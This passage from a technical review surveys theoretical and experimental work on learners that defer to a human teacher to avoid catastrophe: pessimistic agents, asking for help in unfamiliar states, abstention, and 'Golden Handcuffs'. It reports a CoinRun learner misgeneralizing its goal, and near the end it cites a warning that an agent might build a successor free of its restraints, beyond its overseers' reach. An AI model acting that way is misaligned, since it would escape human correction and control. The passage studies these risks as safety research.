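Nobody could run this learner in a complex environment. Its set of models may be infinite, and each model has to account for the entire history. Planning is also impractical, even with a short list of models, because Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm considers every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8⁴⁵⁹ sequences, or more than 10⁴¹⁴. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the same properties, but they did not build one.

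The second result also doesn't limit how many queries the teacher will have to answer. If the chance of a query at step t were 1/√t, for example, it would approach zero, but the learner would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps, and the total would grow without limit. A learner that queried the teacher at each of its first billion steps could also satisfy the result. An organization therefore couldn't use it to decide how long to employ a teacher. Kosoy's bound is too large to help with most such decisions, but it does relate the number of queries to the horizon and the number of hypotheses.

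The first result has the same weakness, because it does not establish when the learner will match the teacher. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they know of none for performance in such general environments, and traps make regret bounds impossible there.

### Pessimism compared with imitation

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that an imitation learner should also be able to match a trusted teacher while asking less and less often, and that it would mostly behave as the teacher does, though perhaps without as strong a safety guarantee. They argue that pessimism is worthwhile because a pessimistic learner may do much better than its teacher.

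The coin example proves this only for a very simple case. For complex tasks, Cohen and Hutter ask how often people fail to notice and use patterns that, given what those people have seen, are 99% likely to be real. Their tentative answer is "very often". A learner with β = 0.99 should be able to use many such patterns, which suggests that it could outperform a human teacher by a useful margin. The paper contains no experiments that test this.

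The argument also shows that preventing disasters conflicts with improving on the teacher. At β = 0.99, the learner can act on any pattern that is more than about 99% certain, but the safety theorem may require a β of 0.99999999 to prevent a particular disaster. With the higher β, the learner can rely on far fewer patterns, so it has less room to improve on its teacher.

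## From 2024: asking for help where no state repeats

The regret bounds of Kosoy and of Maillard and colleagues hold only for environments with a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner in such an environment could eventually query the teacher in every state. A robot with a camera may never receive exactly the same image twice, so it cannot query the teacher in every state and has to judge whether an action the teacher took in one state is also safe in a similar one.

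### Surviving every step

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) begins with a learner whose only task is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step, the learner observes a state and either acts or queries the teacher, who shows an action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The learner never observes the probabilities, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened.

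Regret here is the teacher's chance of surviving the run minus the learner's. A small average risk per step isn't enough, because a learner that adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as runs get longer. This is possible because the learner knows the run's length in advance and can be more careful in a longer one.

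### Local generalization

The learner can use old answers in new states because of an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in state s, and let π_T be the teacher's policy. For any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π_T(s)) − μ(s, π_T(s′))| ≤ L · (distance between s and s′).

In s, the teacher's action for s′ is therefore riskier than the teacher's own choice by at most L times the distance between the two states. Suppose the state is the delivery cart's distance from the edge of a quay, and L is 0.02 per metre. If the teacher drives on at 4 metres, then driving on at 3.6 metres is at most 0.008 riskier than what the teacher would do there.

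A state can be any list of n numbers, not just a position. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing size with a single number might violate the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to know L or the description, but it must be able to measure the distance to the nearest relevant query.

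### Similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, the problem is impossible if the teacher might follow any policy. In Plaut and colleagues' proof, the state is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. An adversary divides this range into equal sections and tosses a coin to choose the safe action for each. The other action carries a slight risk, which is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges. The teacher's answer in one section gives no information about which action is safe in any other.

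In a run of a million steps with 10,000 queries, 100,000 sections and L = 1, at least 90,000 sections never receive a query, and the learner is wrong about half the time in those sections. Each wrong choice adds an average risk of only 1 in 400,000, but there are about 450,000 of them, so the learner has at best about a 32% chance of surviving the run. With the same 10,000 queries but 100 million steps and a million sections, that chance falls to about 4 in a million. The teacher is certain to survive both runs.

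The learner therefore needs to know something about the teacher in advance, and Plaut and colleagues give it a class of policies that includes the teacher's. The class must not be too flexible. Flexibility can be measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of states the class can label in every possible way, or by the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible predictor.

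The VC and Littlestone dimensions can differ greatly. Suppose the teacher turns away whenever the cart is within some unknown distance of the edge. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule turns away at 5 metres but drives on at 3. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing states ever closer to the unknown cutoff.

The guarantees hold in either of two cases:

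- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. States can then arise in any way.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the states are "σ-smooth". This means that at every step, no set of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed baseline distribution.

With σ = 0.1, if the baseline gives a region a 2% chance of containing the next state, the actual chance is at most 20%, so an adversary can't place the next state precisely at the cutoff. Smoothness also excludes some ordinary environments. If driving always moved the cart exactly one metre, the next state would be certain, so the baseline would have to give a sizeable probability to each of infinitely many possible next states, which is impossible.

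### Follow the proposal or ask

The 2024 algorithm and its 2025 successor both combine a predictor of the teacher's actions with a test for unfamiliar states. At each step:

1. The predictor, trained on some of the teacher's earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. The learner looks through its stored states for those where the teacher chose this same action, and finds the one nearest to the current state.
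3. If the distance is at most a threshold ε, the learner takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, it queries the teacher, takes the teacher's action, and stores the state with the answer.

The learner also queries the teacher at random, with the same small probability at every step, to train the predictor. In the 2025 version, when a random query occurs in a familiar state, the learner still takes the action it proposed, even if the teacher's answer differs.

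Suppose the threshold is 0.5 metres and the teacher turns away when within 3.7 metres of the edge. The learner has stored two answers, "drive on" at 6.0 metres and "turn" at 2.0 metres, and its predictor always outputs "drive on".

| Distance from the edge | Nearest stored "drive on" | Difference | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 m | 6.0 m | 0.3 m | Drives on |
| 4.0 m | 6.0 m | 2.0 m | Asks, drives on as the teacher does, and stores the answer |
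| 2.1 m | 4.0 m | 1.9 m | Asks, turns as the teacher does, and stores the answer |
| 3.6 m | 4.0 m | 0.4 m | Drives on, although the teacher would have turned |

At 2.1 metres, the learner has a stored answer from only 0.1 metres away, but the teacher's answer there was to turn, so it doesn't support driving on. At 3.6 metres, the learner makes a mistake, but local generalization limits the added risk to 0.4 × L.

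The predictor limits the number of wrong proposals and the threshold limits the risk each one adds, so the total added risk over the run is at most L · ε times the expected number of wrong proposals. The number of queries in unfamiliar states is also limited. When the learner has to ask even though the proposal is right, the current state is more than ε from every earlier state of the same kind, and only so many such states fit in a given space. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, about 20 fit per action along a 10-metre line, and the same calculation in ten dimensions gives about 10¹³.

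### Three reductions

The 2024 paper left open whether a learner in an MDP with traps and no resets could also earn a high reward while its regret and its number of queries both grow more slowly than the number of steps. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. Their proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

They start with a standard predictor that guesses the teacher's action at every step and then sees the right answer. Because the class contains the teacher's policy, some rule in it is never wrong. Known algorithms then make at most d mistakes when the class has Littlestone dimension d, or on the order of d · log T + 1/σ mistakes over T steps when it has VC dimension d and the states are smooth. The more common bounds, which grow as √T, would be too weak for the rest of the proof.

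The first reduction removes the need for an answer at every step. The learner queries with probability k/T at each step and trains the predictor only on the steps it queries. These steps are a random sample, so a learner that queries one step in 30 makes about 30 mistakes for each one it discovers. The bound on mistakes therefore rises by a factor of T/k.

The second adds the distance test, which turns a limit on the number of mistakes into a limit on the added risk.

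The third turns the limit on added risk into a limit on lost reward, without changing the algorithm. Regret now compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the teacher and one by the learner. A learner that falls into a trap therefore keeps losing reward until the end of its run. Plaut and colleagues split this regret into two parts:

- The part due to states is the reward for the teacher's actions in the teacher's states, minus the reward for the teacher's actions in the learner's states.
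- The part due to actions is the reward for the teacher's actions in the learner's states, minus the reward for the learner's own actions there.

Suppose the teacher earns 1 at each of 100 steps. The learner also earns 1 per step until it drives off the quay at step 20, and 0 from then on. The teacher couldn't earn more in the water either, so the learner's shortfall of 80 is due entirely to states and not to actions.

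To limit the part due to states, the proof redefines μ(s, a) at each step as the probability that the next state belongs to a chosen set, which can be any set of states. The learner never observes μ, so its behaviour can't depend on μ, and the limit on added risk holds for every choice of sets at once. Adding up the steps shows that the learner's probability of being in any given set of states never differs from the teacher's by more than this limit. If the limit is 0.03 and the teacher has a 1% chance of being in the water at step 500, the learner's chance is at most 4%.

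The difference in states therefore changes the expected reward by at most this limit at each step, and by at most T times this limit over T steps. The difference in actions changes the total expected reward by at most the expected number of mistakes, because each mistake lowers the immediate reward by at most 1.

### The final theorem

Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The regret is then of order

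L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of queries is of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + D).

Here D is the expected value of the nth power of the largest distance between any two states in the run. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the 1/σ terms disappear.

Besides the conditions on the policy class and the states, the theorem requires the learner to observe the whole state and the teacher to follow a fixed, deterministic policy. Local generalization must hold for the probabilities of the next state but need not hold for the rewards. The basic version covers two actions, and Plaut and colleagues handle more actions by running one copy of the predictor for each.

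For a million steps, ignoring all the other factors, the main quantities are as follows.

| Quantity | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold, ε | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Random queries, k | 32,000 | 530,000 |
| Wrong proposals, T/k | 32 | 1.9 |
| Added risk over the run | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Regret | 32,000 | 530,000 |

The 2024 algorithm balances queries and risk differently. For n = 1, its bounds give an added risk of about 0.01 with about 100,000 queries.

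### What self-sufficiency means here

Plaut and colleagues describe their learner as becoming self-sufficient because the share of steps with a query approaches zero as T grows. With n = 1, the share is about 3% in a run of a million steps and 1% in a run of 100 million. With n = 10, it is 53% in a run of a million steps and reaches 1% only in a run of 10⁴⁴ steps. Halving the share takes a run 16 times as long when n = 1 and about 4 million times as long when n = 10.

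The teacher can never leave for good, because the total number of queries keeps growing. Within a run of fixed length, the probability of a random query is the same at every step. Longer runs have a lower probability.

The factors left out of the table also matter. With d, L and σ all equal to 1, the term d · log T + 1/σ is about 15 for a million steps. The regret bound for n = 1 is then about 470,000 out of a possible million. For n = 10, the bound guarantees nothing for runs shorter than about 2 × 10⁴⁴ steps, because it exceeds the number of steps.

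Some of this weakness has little to do with traps. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite environments in which every mistake is recoverable. With a teacher, the environment can therefore contain irreversible mistakes without worsening the growth rate, but learning in many dimensions remains difficult.

### The limits, and what demonstrations could add

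Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. One version replaces the policy class with a cover, a finite list of policies that approximates every policy in the class. The cover may need up to (41T)^d policies, or about 7 × 10²² for T = 1 million steps and d = 3, and the learner keeps a weight for each. Techniques exist for avoiding an explicit list, but Plaut and colleagues left them to future work.

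The algorithm also has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states. It learns only from queries, so it ignores near misses that would make a person more careful.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of demonstrations would remove the need to cover the whole space with queries and could significantly improve the bounds, although they have not proved a new bound. In the example with n = 1, if the states span a width of 1, about 1,000 stored states per action would cover the line, and recorded traces could provide them before the first step. The learner would still make its random queries, which account for most of the 32,000, unless the traces also trained the predictor. To train it, the states in the traces would have to resemble those the learner will meet, as in the earlier results on coverage.

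Regret is measured relative to the teacher, so demonstrations would not raise the standard the learner has to reach. The learner never observes a reward, so it cannot discover that a shortcut is better than the teacher's route. Kosoy's learner, which knows the rewards, can outperform its teacher. A guarantee relative to the teacher is also of little use if the teacher is unsafe. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues wrote that if no almost-always-safe teacher exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid the application.

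### Testing whether learners notice the unfamiliar

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested ways of recognizing unfamiliar states in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the learner in effect learned to run right. In the test levels the coin was elsewhere, and the learner ignored it. The teacher was a second program trained on the test levels.

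Five methods asked the teacher for help when the learner was uncertain which action to take. Two others used an anomaly detector, one on the screen image and the other on the learner's internal representation of it. All seven did better than the learner alone. But a learner that asked equally often at random times clearly outperformed the five uncertainty methods and roughly matched the two detectors. With the uncertainty methods, the learner mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

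To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves. Both far outperformed every other method. The controller given the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the learner's internal representation asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the learner's representation leaves out the coin.

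This is a serious problem for any method that relies on distance. In such a representation, two states that differ only in the coin's position would be almost identical, even though they require different actions. Local generalization would fail, and the learner would follow its proposed action without asking for help. The evidence comes from one game and one training method, so other learners may represent more of what they see.

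*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, also found no reliable method. It evaluated 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, with more than 2,600 policies in total. The learner trains without the teacher. In the test, it faces unfamiliar tasks and decides at each step whether it or the teacher should act. To choose a policy without seeing the test, Danesh and colleagues simulate the test on the training tasks, using the trained learner as the teacher and a weaker version, trained on fewer tasks, as the learner.

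No method was consistently the best, and the methods fell substantially short of a near-optimal policy trained on the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues attribute this gap to the simple kinds of policy considered, not to the rehearsal.

### Caution without a teacher

A teacher may not be available. Liaw and Plaut argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) that there may be too many AI systems for each to have a human supervisor, and that a system may have to act safely before help arrives. Their learner chooses between abstaining, which gives a reward of 0, and following an existing policy, which gives a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. It starts with one familiar situation where the policy does well, and it knows how fast the reward can change with distance from that situation.

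The learner can therefore experiment nearby, where the possible loss is bearable. Beyond a distance of ln T, which is 13.8 for a million steps, it is pessimistic and abstains. Within that distance it is optimistic. It divides the space into small cells and keeps following the policy in each cell until the results show that this does harm.

Its regret grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors and a term for situations beyond the limit. For n = 1 and a million steps, this power is 10,000, but the logarithmic factors multiply it by about 190. If every situation is beyond the limit, no learner can avoid linear regret, because it has no safe place to experiment. The model also has no traps in the sense of states the learner can't leave, since an action affects the current reward but not later situations.

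### Handing over when confidence falls

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the teacher but do not use distances. They revise Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic learner. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the new learner treats a reward as low as −B as possible, for some large B. After a long period of good rewards, the loss it could expect from trying something new is therefore much larger than the potential gain.

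A teacher takes over when the learner's estimate of its future value falls to −1 or below. The teacher also takes over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the learner can discover good strategies. These exploratory periods take up on the order of T^(2/3) · log T steps, regardless of the number of dimensions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is about 345,000 of the first million steps.

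The expected number of steps on which the learner defers for safety has a fixed limit, however long the run. If w is the learner's initial belief in the true environment, this limit is

(B/(1−γ)) · ln(1/w).

Cohen and Hutter had no such rates. The regret relative to the best of several teachers grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), but it again leaves out the lasting harm from earlier mistakes, so a separate theorem covers traps. If B is at least 2^(K+C), the learner's own policy will never cause a given event before a teacher does. Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize the event, and C is an unknown constant.

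Each extra bit in the description of a disaster therefore doubles the required B, which doubles the limit on safety deferrals. Even if C were 0, an event with a 20-bit description would require a B of about a million. With γ = 0.9 and w = one in a million, the limit would then be about 145 million steps.

No computer can run this learner exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave practical approximations to future work. The learner treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may avoid a harmless achievement that is beyond its teachers' abilities. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the learner might build a successor without the same restraints. A teacher who took control of the original learner might then be unable to stop the successor.
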